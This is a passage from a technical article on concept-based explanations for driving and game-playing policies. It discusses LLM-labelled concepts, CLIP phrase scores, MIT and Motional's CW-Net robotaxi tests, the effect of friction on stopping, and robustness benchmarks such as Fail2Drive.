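Eight human evaluators also did badly on the same questions, scoring between 0.22 and 0.49 on speed and between 0.27 and 0.40 on acceleration. The reference labels came from written captions, and a caption that described a car "moving straight at a high speed" became a label of no acceleration, even though it didn't mention acceleration. Brusnicki and colleagues checked the distinct scenarios against video but acknowledge that the labels may contain errors. People also had to choose their own thresholds for categories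 such as "high speed". So some of the low scores reflect poorly defined concepts, which a better model can't fix.

The car's own speed is also the easy case in practice, since the wheels measure it, but a planner needs to know how everything else is moving. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, tested 23 models on 4,303 questions about synchronised video from six cameras. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 86.8 out of 100 on the car's own motion, compared with 88.8 for people. It scored 65.4 on the motion of other objects and 62.3 on relative motion, where people scored 80.3 and 87.5. Averaged over these three tasks and object tracking, GPT-4o scored 54.1, GPT-5.5 68.9 and people 86.7, so GPT-5.5 closed nearly half of the gap between GPT-4o and people. A model drafted the questions and people then removed faulty ones, so the exact scores are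 less certain than the pattern.

Three models specialised for driving or robotics scored above 95 on questions about what the car should do, but the specialised models averaged between 28.1 and 34.0 on motion. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to general driving habits. A model that has misread the scene can still often be right by answering "Slow down and keep your distance". As in Pong, a correct decision is therefore weak evidence that the model's concept labels are right.

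Driving-specific training improves distance estimates. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that this training cut the root mean square error on one benchmark by 40.9%, to 7.78, presumably in metres. An error that large would prevent a model from reliably distinguishing a cyclist 12 m ahead from one 24 m ahead, although the average includes distant objects, for which errors tend to be larger. The improvement apparently comes from familiar cues, such as the regular spacing of parked cars and lane markings, so it might not carry over to roads without them.

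Small models that could run in a car have additional problems. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that they struggle to tell left from right. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes failures where the network never encoded the relevant information from failures where it did but still answered wrongly. A probe could recover the answer only in the second kind. Even an object's presence becomes harder to read from the activations as the object gets further away.

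Query time matters less for labelling than for driving, because a manufacturer can run a large model offline and train a small predictor on its answers. But the most accurate model in the study by Brusnicki and colleagues took 2.4 seconds per query, so labelling 4 million frames one after another would take 111 days. Labelling only selected frames, as LICORICE does, would still be worthwhile.

Occlusion raises a different problem, since the evidence may be missing from the image and a yes-or-no label cannot record that the view is blocked. In an example from *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), a black patch covers the centre of a street photograph. The model marks car, truck and bus as "false" in its checklist, but in the same output it rates the overall decision as uncertain because the patch hides much of the scene.

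Models can learn to guess what is hidden. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) selected street scenes in which seeing a hidden road user would have greatly changed the car's planned path. After training on 1,000 such scenes, small models identified these road users better than larger models without that training, though they were still guessing from visible clues.

### Concept Gridlock: phrases instead of labels

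Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, avoid labelling altogether. They use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, which converts images and phrases into vectors that point in similar directions when the two match. Their vocabulary has 643 phrases, some written by GPT-3.5 and others adapted from human descriptions of street scenes. For an image vector u and a phrase vector v, the concept score is the cosine of the angle between them:

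sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

A frame thus becomes 643 scores for phrases such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway". A Longformer, a network designed for long sequences, uses the scores from successive frames to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The system learns from recorded driving, not from reward. Its two datasets are Comma2k19, which contains mostly motorway commutes in California, and NuScenes, which contains city driving. The errors measure how closely its predictions match the recordings. Because the network never controls a car, it never has to label the unfamiliar states that its own mistakes would lead to. LICORICE's repeated rounds address that problem.

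On Comma2k19, using the same Longformer, the average distance error was 0.97 with the phrases and 3.79 with features from an ordinary image network. An earlier specialised model had a distance error of 0.28. The phrases did worse than the image features on steering, with an error of 0.7 against 0.03. On NuScenes, the phrases gave a distance error of 4.21, against 0.74 for the specialised model. Echterhoff and colleagues call their results competitive, which is true against some of the alternatives.

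It is less clear that the phrases explain the predictions. The Longformer also receives the car's past speed, past steering angles and past distances to the vehicle ahead. A network can predict the next distance fairly well from the previous one without any phrases, so the concept scores are not a true bottleneck. The paper reports no tests of whether changing a phrase's score changes the prediction.

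Another puzzling result is that discarding most of the vocabulary at random improved the predictions. With 100 randomly chosen phrases, the distance error fell from 0.97 to 0.22 on Comma2k19 and from 4.21 to 0.51 on NuScenes, where just 48 random phrases reduced it to 0.02. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many phrases are near-duplicates and that others describe details too fine for images of 224 × 224 pixels. Overfitting is another possible reason, since they used only 250 NuScenes scenes and tested on a tenth of them. Whatever the cause, such large gains from random cuts make accuracy weak evidence that the phrases capture the reasons for the driving.

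Crowdworkers checked whether the phrases described the scenes. By majority vote, at least one of the top three phrases was correct in 94% of the NuScenes samples and 90% of the Comma2k19 samples. In the individual judgements, all three were correct only 23% and 19% of the time, respectively, so a passenger who read all three would usually read at least one wrong phrase. CLIP can score every phrase with almost no effort, but training minimises only the errors in steering and distance, so it does not correct wrong scores.

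### What better perception would fix

The LICORICE experiments partly test whether better perception models would solve these problems, because they compare GPT-4o's labels with exact ones for the same games and concepts. Exact labels raised the reward from 6% to 100% in CartPole, from 22% to 100% in Boxing and from 13% to 100% in Pong. In these games, nearly all of the loss came from labelling errors, and a better annotator would remove it.

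Even with exact labels, however, the concept predictor got 24% of the values wrong in Pong after 5,000 labels, while the method with unlimited labels reduced the error to practically zero. Better perception models could help by making more labels available. They could also reduce misjudged distances and confusion between left and right, at least when the image contains enough information.

Sensor data doesn't always determine whether a concept applies, even when the training labels are correct. Suppose a simulator labels every frame correctly for "someone is about to step out from behind the bus", and the label is true in 3% of scenes that look identical. A yes-or-no predictor makes the fewest mistakes by always answering no, which is right 97% of the time, but then the policy never receives a warning. A predictor that outputs a probability of 0.03 would let the policy slow down, but the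 concept would then describe a risk rather than whether someone is about to step out. An engineer who read 0.03 as "no" would misunderstand why the car braked.

People would still disagree about which pedestrians are "about to cross" even if perception improved. A model trained on several people's answers can learn how often they say yes, but it cannot determine who is right.

Perfect labels do not reduce the abstraction error either, because the label "close to cyclist" is correct at both 24 m and 12 m. This problem does not show up in LICORICE's games, because their concepts include the positions and velocities that the agent needs.

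## Named concepts tested on a real self-driving car

Most concept-based policies have run only in games or driving simulators, but CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) ran on a robotaxi. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final paper on 2 September 2026.

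CW-Net builds on PW-Net, the Prototype-Wrapper Network, which also adds an explanatory layer to a trained network. PW-Net explains a decision by comparing the current situation with prototypes, which are example situations that people have chosen. A passenger might learn that the car is braking because the scene resembles an earlier one, but would still have to work out which similarity matters. CW-Net instead uses named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle".

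### A new last layer for an existing planner

Motional's planner considers a set of candidate trajectories, gives each one a score and picks the highest. Its last layer, the reward layer, computes the score from the activations of the layers before it. CW-Net freezes those earlier layers, so their parameters no longer change, and replaces the reward layer with two new parts. Each candidate trajectory τ then goes through three steps:

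1. The frozen layers convert the traffic situation and the trajectory into activations z(τ).
2. A concept classifier g converts the activations into a probability for each concept.
3. A new reward layer r computes the score from these probabilities and nothing else.

The score is therefore

R(τ) = r(g(z(τ))),

which is a concept bottleneck inside a planner. Because r receives only concept values, these must differ from one candidate to the next. If they described only the scene, every trajectory would get the same score.

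Suppose the car on the street with the bus has three candidates and three concepts. Let r be a weighted sum of the concepts, with weights of −4 for "close to cyclist", −2 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and −1 for "slow". All the numbers are invented.

| Trajectory | Close to cyclist | Approaching stopped vehicle | Slow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold speed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −5.3 |
| brake gently | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
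| brake firmly | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −2.3 |

The car brakes firmly, and an engineer can see that the cyclist contributes most to the difference between that trajectory and holding speed.

According to MIT News, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. Labelling them by hand at ten seconds per scene would take one person about 180 working years, so software presumably produced most of the labels. The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions.

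CW-Net leaves the original model's frozen layers unchanged, but the original reward layer no longer chooses the trajectory. The explanations therefore apply to a modified planner, although MIT News says that CW-Net leaves the original model unaltered. This was not a drawback on the test track, because the car ran the modified planner.

### What kind of planner it was

Two facts limit what CW-Net can show about reinforcement learning from sensor data.

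First, the planner did not learn by trial and error. Its training method was *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In a common version, the probability that a human driver chooses trajectory τᵢ is

P(τᵢ) = exp(R(τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ)),

where the sum covers all candidates. The scores in the table would give probabilities of 3% for holding speed, 28% for braking gently and 69% for braking firmly. If the human driver in the recording braked gently, training would raise the score of that trajectory relative to the other two.

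A planner trained this way learns to rank trajectories as people do. A policy trained on reward may instead learn to drive in ways no person would choose, and may depend on quantities people have never needed to name. The vocabulary's success with the planner therefore does not show that it would work for such a policy.

Second, the planner receives an object list, so CW-Net avoids most of the problem of finding a cyclist in pixels.

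CW-Net's trained classifier takes the planner's activations as input, so it can indicate whether information about a cyclist has reached the part of the network that scores trajectories. "Close to cyclist" would be easy to calculate from an object list, but that would only describe the street. The difference mattered in one of the road tests.

### Parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the team used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner, which performed competitively but had notable gaps. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel and could see the concept values on a display. The preprint describes three situations in which these values helped explain what the car did.

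In the case with parked vehicles, unlike the other two, a parallel classifier read the planner's activations and supplied the display but had no control over the car. It was therefore a probe, and a concept's displayed value could rise whenever the car slowed down without affecting the braking. Moving the parked vehicles and repeating the drive can show whether they affect the car, but not that the planner relies on the named concept. This case is evidence that a concept display can be useful to a driver, but it does not test the bottleneck.

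In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", but there was no vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, and reports that the explanation helped the team fix the fault.

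Removing the cone disproved the driver's theory, but other causes remained possible. The planner may have learned that cars often stop in places with a similar layout, and "approaching stopped vehicle" may have been the closest available name for that pattern. A more direct test would set the concept to 0 for every candidate trajectory. If the car would then drive on, the stop depended on the concept's unit, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether "approaching stopped vehicle" is the right name for what activates it.

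In the third case, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value of the cyclist concept stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup braking system had stopped the car.

Published accounts differ on what had gone wrong. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". Tomov writes that the car did detect him but that the planner was not basing its decisions on him. The technology newsletter The Rundown gives the most specific explanation. It reports in *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not configured to take cyclists as input.

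A rule that calculated "close to cyclist" from the perception system's list would have returned 1 and reinforced the driver's mistaken belief. The low value was more useful because it came from the planner.

In the same case, the emergency system, which works outside the planner, braked the car without any concept triggering it. This contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the car can identify which one. CW-Net's guarantee covers only the choice of trajectory, so to explain every stop to a passenger, the display would also have to indicate when another system has overruled the planner.

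### Good driving with poor concept predictions

Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1%. The preprint's figures for the concepts are much worse. It reports results for vocabularies of 8 and 10 concepts, with a mean F1 score of 0.31. F1 was 0.82 for "slow" and about 0 for "bike". Without "slow", the mean would fall to about 0.25 with either vocabulary.

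These accuracy figures date from 2024, and the published version may have better ones. MIT News calls the concepts accurate but gives no number, while The Rundown notes that the paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

A low F1 score is compatible with a high share of correct answers when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept is true in 1% of scenes, and the classifier catches 90% of these cases but also gives a false alarm in 5% of the other scenes. It is then right 95% of the time. But there are 495 false alarms for every 90 correct detections, so only 15% of its alarms are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of that share and the share of cases caught:

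F1 = 2 × 0.15 × 0.90 / (0.15 + 0.90) ≈ 0.26.

The classifier in this example would still be useful, because an alarm raises the probability that the concept is present from 1% to 15%. But a driver who assumed every alarm was correct would usually be wrong.

An F1 score near 0, by contrast, means that the classifier misses almost all real cases or that almost all of its alarms are false. Such a score would be expected for "bike" if the planner in the preprint's evaluation received no data on cyclists, as in the road test. The classifier's only input is the planner's activations, which would then contain no information about cyclists except indirect clues from the movements of other road users.

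This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. They compare the classifier's output with labels of what was on the street, so they combine two kinds of error. Sometimes the planner has the right information and the classifier misreads it, which makes the explanation misleading. Other times the planner's information is missing or wrong and the classifier reports this correctly, which is what a safety driver wants to know.

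### Where the missing information could be

A reward layer whose only input is the concept values can drive almost as well as the original, which is surprising if the concepts are so often wrong. One possible explanation is leakage, where the concept values carry more information than their names suggest.

Because the values are probabilities, they can carry information beyond whether each concept applies. In the invented example above, rounding them to 0 or 1 would turn both gentle and firm braking into (0, 0, 1), so both would receive the same score. The unrounded values differ, and 0.8 versus 0.9 for "slow" may reflect how hard the car brakes. A person who reads both values as "slow" misses a difference that determines which trajectory the car follows.

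Training could encourage this. If training to imitate the original planner also adjusts the classifier, it rewards any change in the concept values that helps rank trajectories, whether or not the change fits the concept's name. Even if it adjusts only the new reward layer, the classifier's probabilities come from activations that were already useful for ranking trajectories. Some of the ranking information in those activations can pass through the classifier by accident, and the reward layer can learn to use it.

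But a difference of less than 1% doesn't prove leakage. Much everyday driving consists of following a lane and keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, and a few concepts may be enough for that. Neighbouring candidate trajectories can also be so similar that choosing the second best has little effect. And an average can hide poor handling of cyclists. The experimental planner was competitive overall even though it was blind to them.

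Two experiments would help distinguish these explanations. In one, engineers would round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer, retrain that layer and measure the driving again. If the car drove about as well as before, the extra detail in the values would not have mattered much. In the other, they would replace the predicted values with correct ones, as Koh and colleagues did with their x-ray model. If this made the driving worse, the reward layer would have been relying on something in the predictions other than the named concepts.

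The replacement test needs care here, because correct values would also give the planner information it never had. Given a correct "close to cyclist" value, a planner that never received cyclists as input might seem to improve or might behave erratically, since its reward layer never learned to use a working cyclist concept. The engineers would have to examine concepts the frozen layers can represent, such as "slow", separately from those they cannot.

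### Can a silent concept be informative?

Kenny and colleagues respond to the low accuracy figures by arguing that a concept's failure to activate is also informative. If a cyclist is in plain view and activation of the cyclist concept stays low, the driver learns that the planner may not be taking the cyclist into account. The cyclist case seems to confirm this, because the driver became more cautious and the planner had chosen a dangerous trajectory.

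How much the driver can infer depends on how the concept behaves when the planner does take cyclists into account. Suppose that the driver initially considers it equally likely that the planner responds to the cyclist and that it does not. Suppose also that the concept always stays low when the planner does not respond to him. If the concept activates in 90% of the cases where the planner does respond, a low value raises the probability of a blind planner from 50% to

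0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

If the concept activates in only 5% of those cases, the probability rises to just 51%. The driver sees the same low value each time, but in the second case it provides almost no information, because the concept would usually have stayed low anyway.

An F1 score of about 0 for "bike" might suggest that the real classifier resembles the second case, but it isn't conclusive if the planner never received data about cyclists, because the concept then had no chance to activate for the right reason. A better test would be to add cyclists to the planner's input, retrain the system and see whether the concept activates. If it did, its earlier failure to activate would have been good evidence that the planner wasn't receiving data about cyclists. If it still didn't activate, the driver's caution on the track would have been justified only by luck.

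The design of CW-Net offers some support for the reply. In the version that controls the car, a cyclist concept that stays at zero for every candidate trajectory cannot affect which one is chosen. A zero from a parallel classifier would be weaker evidence, because the original reward layer could use cyclist information that the classifier had missed. But the controlling version can still respond to cyclists through its other units. If the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose slightly near cyclists, the car might slow down for them even though the cyclist concept stayed at zero. The planner's configuration settled the case because it ruled out any direct response to cyclists through any unit.

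Applying the reply to every error would also mean that no observation on the road could count against the classifier. If a concept failed to activate, that would be taken as evidence that the planner missed something. If it activated for no visible reason, as at the cone, that would be taken as evidence that the planner detected something that wasn't there. To support the reply, engineers need a separate way to find out what the planner does, such as changing the scene, overwriting a concept value or inspecting the inputs. The road tests provided this for the cone and the cyclist, so the display was useful there as a source of hypotheses that engineers could check.

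The two kinds of error also have different consequences for a safety driver. If the cyclist concept's activation stays low although the planner has detected the cyclist, the driver slows down unnecessarily. If the concept activates although the planner is not accounting for the cyclist, the driver may trust the car when they need to intervene. A mean F1 score does not distinguish between these errors, so a system meant to warn drivers would need separate figures for each.

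### How much the explanations helped people

The road cases involved a professional driver on a few runs, so the researchers also ran online studies. According to The Rundown, one study in the published paper had 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. A separate study of situational awareness analysed 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The 2024 preprint reports a study of 120 people. The published study may be the same one with 21 people excluded, or it may be new.

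In the study of 99 people, the explanations helped participants predict the car's behaviour, including in surprising situations. The comparison with speed and steering makes this result more convincing because it addresses the objection that any extra information about the car would have helped.

It is less clear whether the explanations helped people because they gave the planner's real reasons. A person was driving the car in the public-road recordings used in the study of 99 people, so any concept values shown beside those recordings had not caused the car's movements. The values might have helped by drawing attention to relevant parts of the scene, or because a planner trained on human driving responds to much the same things as a human driver.

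People can also learn to use a signal that has the wrong name. If the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" regularly rises a second before the car brakes, people can use it to predict braking whether or not a vehicle is there. This may partly explain why badly predicted concepts were still useful. A study could test this by showing one group the usual display and another the same values with neutral labels such as "signal A". If both groups predicted equally well, the names would not have helped. If the named display improved predictions only in ordinary scenes, it might give people false confidence in unusual ones.

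Predicting what a car will do in a recording is also easier than intervening in time during a drive. The Rundown, citing the researchers' project page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them. At 15 m/s, a driver who spends two seconds reading the display travels 30 m, which is more than the distance to the cyclist on the street with the bus. An engineer who reviews a recording after the drive has no such time limit and can replay the scene with a changed concept value to check whether the explanation was right. The project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner, and The Rundown adds that nobody has yet established whether it reduces crashes.

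## Small changes that the vocabulary misses

If it were raining on the street with the bus, the car should drive differently, but none of the six concepts would change. The bus would still count as a stopped vehicle, and the cyclist would still be close. A vocabulary can also fail in the opposite way, when a change too small to affect the right action switches a concept on or off.

### The same words on a slippery road

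A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops within

d = v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². The formula leaves out the time before the brakes engage. From 15 m/s, the car needs 16.4 m on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and 28.7 m on a slippery one with μ = 0.4.

Suppose an obstacle lies 25 m ahead. On the dry road the car stops with more than 8 m to spare, but on the slippery road it hits the obstacle at about 5.4 m/s (19 km/h). "Obstacle ahead" and "driving fast" (threshold 10 m/s) both have the value 1 on either road. At 14 m/s the car would have stopped just in time on the slippery road, so a good driver would slow down slightly in the rain before any obstacle appeared. No concept in the vocabulary could express the reason.

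Adding the concept "slippery road" would restore the distinction, but a predictor would need an input from which to estimate its value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), which deals with drifting cars, describes friction as hard to measure directly, even though it strongly affects how a vehicle moves.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, tested how simulated driving policies cope with a change in friction. They trained two policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One trained only on dry roads. The other had wet roads in 10% of its training and received the surface type and water film thickness as extra inputs. Both were tested on 64 unfamiliar road layouts, on dry asphalt (μ = 1.1) and on moderately wet asphalt (μ = 0.86). Between 77% and 78% of vehicles reached their goal for both policies on both surfaces, which Zhu and colleagues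 call a negative result for friction-aware navigation.

The margin for error did change, as measured by the hardest braking each vehicle would have needed at any moment to avoid hitting a neighbour. On the wet road, the average rose from 50.2 to 58.7 m/s² for the policy without friction information and fell from 37.1 to 27.8 m/s² for the policy with it. Tyres with μ = 1.1 can slow a car by only about 11 m/s², so very close passes and collisions probably dominate these averages. The comparison also involves only one trained copy of each policy, and the two differed in training as well as inputs. Even so, counting only arrivals would have missed a change in risk.

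The car's physics can matter even more. Zhu and colleagues trained another policy in a simplified simulator where cars have no suspension and never slip sideways. It reached its goal every time there, but only 47.3% of the time under more realistic physics. The road layouts and observations were the same, so no one could have predicted the drop using only a vocabulary for roads and traffic.

*Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) tested small physical race cars on a track with 30% to 39% less friction than their training tracks and reports that this significantly impeded adaptation. The track layout was also new, so friction may not be the only cause.

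Some changes that the vocabulary doesn't name are harmless. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) added road slopes of up to 3 degrees without giving the controllers any information about them. The reinforcement learning policy still followed its path with an error of about 0.31 m, while the error of a conventional controller, which plans with equations for a flat road, rose from 0.47 to 0.52 m. An omitted quantity is a problem only when it changes which action is best. For example, friction determines whether the car can stop for an obstacle 25 m ahead, but the car can stop on either road if the obstacle is 60 m ahead.

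### A description that changes at a line

Suppose the car is following the cyclist at low speed and "close" means within 3 m. The concept has the value 1 at 2.9 m and 0 at 3.1 m, although the right action is the same at both distances. If the bottleneck passes on only zeros and ones, nothing in the policy's input shows that the two situations are nearly identical, so it may brake in one and accelerate in the other. The explanation changes too, so a passenger reads that the car has come close to a cyclist when nothing important has happened.

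Measurement noise makes this worse. If the true distance is 3.1 m and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, 31% of measurements fall below 3 m. With ten independent measurements a second, the concept would switch about four times a second. Engineers can reduce the flicker with two thresholds, such as switching the concept on below 2.8 m and off above 3.2 m. But between the thresholds the concept keeps its previous value, so two identical scenes can have different descriptions.

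The abstraction error does not register this fault, because it compares only states that have the same description.

### What finer categories can repair

Cutting distances and speeds into more categories would capture smaller changes, but it quickly multiplies the possible descriptions. Going from two categories to four for each of ten quantities raises the number from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. A car that makes ten decisions a second would need 29 hours to encounter all of these, even if none repeated. Most combinations will never occur, but some of the rare ones are dangerous, and the policy will have few examples of them.

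Four categories would still be coarse. If distances run up to 100 m, four equal categories are each 25 m wide, so cyclists at 6 m and 24 m would still fall in the same one. Each quantity would also have three cut points instead of one, so there would be more values near which noise could change the category. Friction would still be missing, however finely distance and speed were divided.

A fixed cut point is also unreliable because the safe distance depends on several quantities together. On the dry road, the car needs 16.4 m to stop from 15 m/s but only 7.3 m from 10 m/s, so any single threshold for "close" is too cautious at one speed or too lax at the other. The yes-or-no concept "can stop in time" accounts for speed and friction together, since it is true when v²/(2μg) is smaller than the gap. However, someone has to know the formula, and the car has to estimate μ. If the estimate is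 0.5 when the true value is 0.4, the calculated stopping distance is 22.9 m, and the concept is wrongly true for the obstacle at 25 m. Without a formula, engineers can fit the cut points to the value function so that they fall where the best action changes.

Continuous concept values remove the cut points, so the inputs for 2.9 m and 3.1 m become nearly equal, and the policy can brake harder as the gap closes. However, continuous values are harder to interpret. "Close to cyclist" suggests a reason for braking, but to understand "distance 14.2 m, speed 11.8 m/s, friction 0.4", the reader must know how the policy combines the measurements. A passenger could not follow ten such numbers in traffic, though an engineer with a recording could find a threshold for that scene by varying one number at a time until the action changed.

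A predictor's score of 0.9 for "close" measures confidence that the cyclist is within the threshold, not how far away he is, so the score is not a continuous value in this sense.

### Recoloured games and missing cones

Trained policies often react to changes that no sensible vocabulary would include. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most of the changes made a game easier or left its difficulty unchanged. The agents trained on the original games, most for 200 million frames, and then played 32 variations of 17 games without further training. The table gives typical scores for agents trained with PPO and DQN, an older algorithm that learns action values.

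| Game and change | Algorithm | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | PPO | 391 | 4 |
| Breakout, all blocks turned red | PPO | 391 | 413 |
| River Raid, different colours | DQN | 14,030 | 439 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | DQN | 4,173 | 475 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | PPO | 1,406 | 1,158 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | PPO | 31 | 8 |

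In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a road, so stopping the cars makes the game trivial. More than 120 people played 15 of the games, each with one variation, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and their scores rose on 13.

The recolouring changes the policy's behaviour in Breakout, but it doesn't change the right move or how a vocabulary of ball and paddle positions would describe the game. That vocabulary is adequate for the game but not for explaining this policy, which evidently depends on how bright the paddle and ball are (the PPO agents receive greyscale images).

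As Blüml and colleagues expected, colour changes barely affected policies that act on objects instead of pixels. Most gameplay changes still lowered their performance, although SCoBots, which choose actions from named concepts with a decision tree, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Object concepts therefore protect a policy mainly against changes in appearance, and only while the detector still finds the objects. *JAXtari* (2026) has since rebuilt Atari games with editable rules and object lists, which makes such tests easier to design.

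Driving models have similar weaknesses. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair share a location and traffic, but one includes something that the usual scenarios lack, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. The success rate of a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator dropped by 1.8%, so the altered routes were solvable.

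One of the models, PlanT 2.0, receives exact object positions, so faulty perception cannot explain its errors. On a route with roadworks it scored 100 out of 100. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, it scored 0. "Lane blocked by roadworks" would be true in both versions, but the model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones. By contrast, stickers and snow on stop signs did not affect three of the four best models, and most models ignored objects that did not block their path.

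These seven models learned from demonstrations, so policies trained by reinforcement learning may not drop by the same amount. In *V-Max* (2025), noise in the car's starting state lowered an imitation policy's score from 0.75 to 0.25, but lowered a reinforcement learning policy's score only from 0.88 to 0.83. During trial and error, a policy gets into awkward positions that careful human drivers rarely get into, so it gets practice recovering from them.

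Tolerance of sensor noise also depends on training. The path-following policy was trained with noise of standard deviation 0.02 and stayed just as accurate with noise up to that level, but *Energy-Aware Path Following* reports that accuracy fell sharply beyond 0.05. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added random disturbances of size 0.05 to the observations of driving policies. One policy's actions shifted by at most 0.15, while another's occasionally shifted by more than 0.2, which the paper describes as enough to make the ride unpleasant but not necessarily dangerous.

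### A failed policy or a failed explanation

When a policy crashes after a small change, the explanation of its behavior may still be accurate. On a blocked road in *Fail2Drive*, the model TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. A list of its detections would have been accurate, and the fault was in the policy.

The reverse happened with cars parked at odd angles. TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, wrongly predicted the usual parking angle but sometimes still drove around the cars correctly.

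SimLingo produces sentences as well as a trajectory. When pedestrians walked along its lane, it collided with them in 87% of cases, and it often slowed down while its sentences described a car or cyclist that did not exist. An engineer who trusted those sentences would have looked for a fault in how the model follows vehicles, but the model had failed to recognise the pedestrians.

Editing the scene tests a stated reason more directly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removed pedestrians from real camera frames and compared the trajectories that six driving policies planned with and without them. Where the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of responses were genuine avoidance. Across the 246 scenes, the median change in planned distance was at most 0.08 m for every policy. If a display had given "pedestrian ahead" as the reason for the plan, it would usually have been wrong, even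 though the pedestrian was there. The policies planned from recorded frames and did not continue driving, so they might have reacted later.

Maps of what a network attends to cannot replace such tests. Blüml and colleagues point out that in Pong these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, even for an agent that uses its opponent's paddle to track the ball.

### Concept predictors in new conditions

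Concept models have their own ways of failing when conditions change. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists misread concepts, missing concepts, and failures in the part of the network that turns concepts into an output. In a town with many more cyclists, for example, every concept value may be correct, but the part that chooses actions may still fail because its training included few such combinations.

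Studies of image classifiers disagree on whether bottlenecks make models less sensitive to small changes in the input, which would partly compensate for their limits. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers built on the same image network, using an image generator that could either shift the whole picture slightly or flip named attributes.

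On bird images with 15 concepts, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength of disturbance. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant only when five attributes had flipped. On an easier set with ten classes, both models almost never changed their answers. How far the bottleneck's own values moved predicted changed answers better than the number of flipped attributes did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts where a model is sensitive but does not reliably make it less sensitive.

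Adapting a model to sensor noise may improve its driving but make its explanations less reliable. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), adapting five driving models to severe camera noise while they were in use raised all five driving scores on ten simulated routes, with the best available configuration reported for each. But if adaptation changes a network's internal activations, a concept probe trained beforehand may no longer read them correctly.

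### A bottleneck that made adaptation easier

Concepts can also help an agent adjust to a change. When an ordinary network learns about a new situation, the updates may overwrite knowledge that is still correct. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tried to prevent this by adding a concept bottleneck to a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions and lets the policy practise on its predictions.

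The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that picked up objects and put them elsewhere. Its concepts mostly recorded which objects were present, and an extra unnamed channel carried whatever the concepts left out. After pre-training, the concept predictions were 91.9% accurate on average. The agent learned one task and then had to adapt to another. Balloch compared it with agents that had the same bottleneck but no concept labels.

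With labels, the agent adapted more efficiently when it had to grasp a different object or when an object newly blocked or cleared its path. It had no advantage when only the target's position or the arm's starting position changed. This fits the vocabulary, which named objects but not positions. The thesis gives the results as learning curves without a table, and the adaptation comparison leaves out an ordinary world model without a bottleneck. The comparison therefore supports labelling the concepts more than having a bottleneck.

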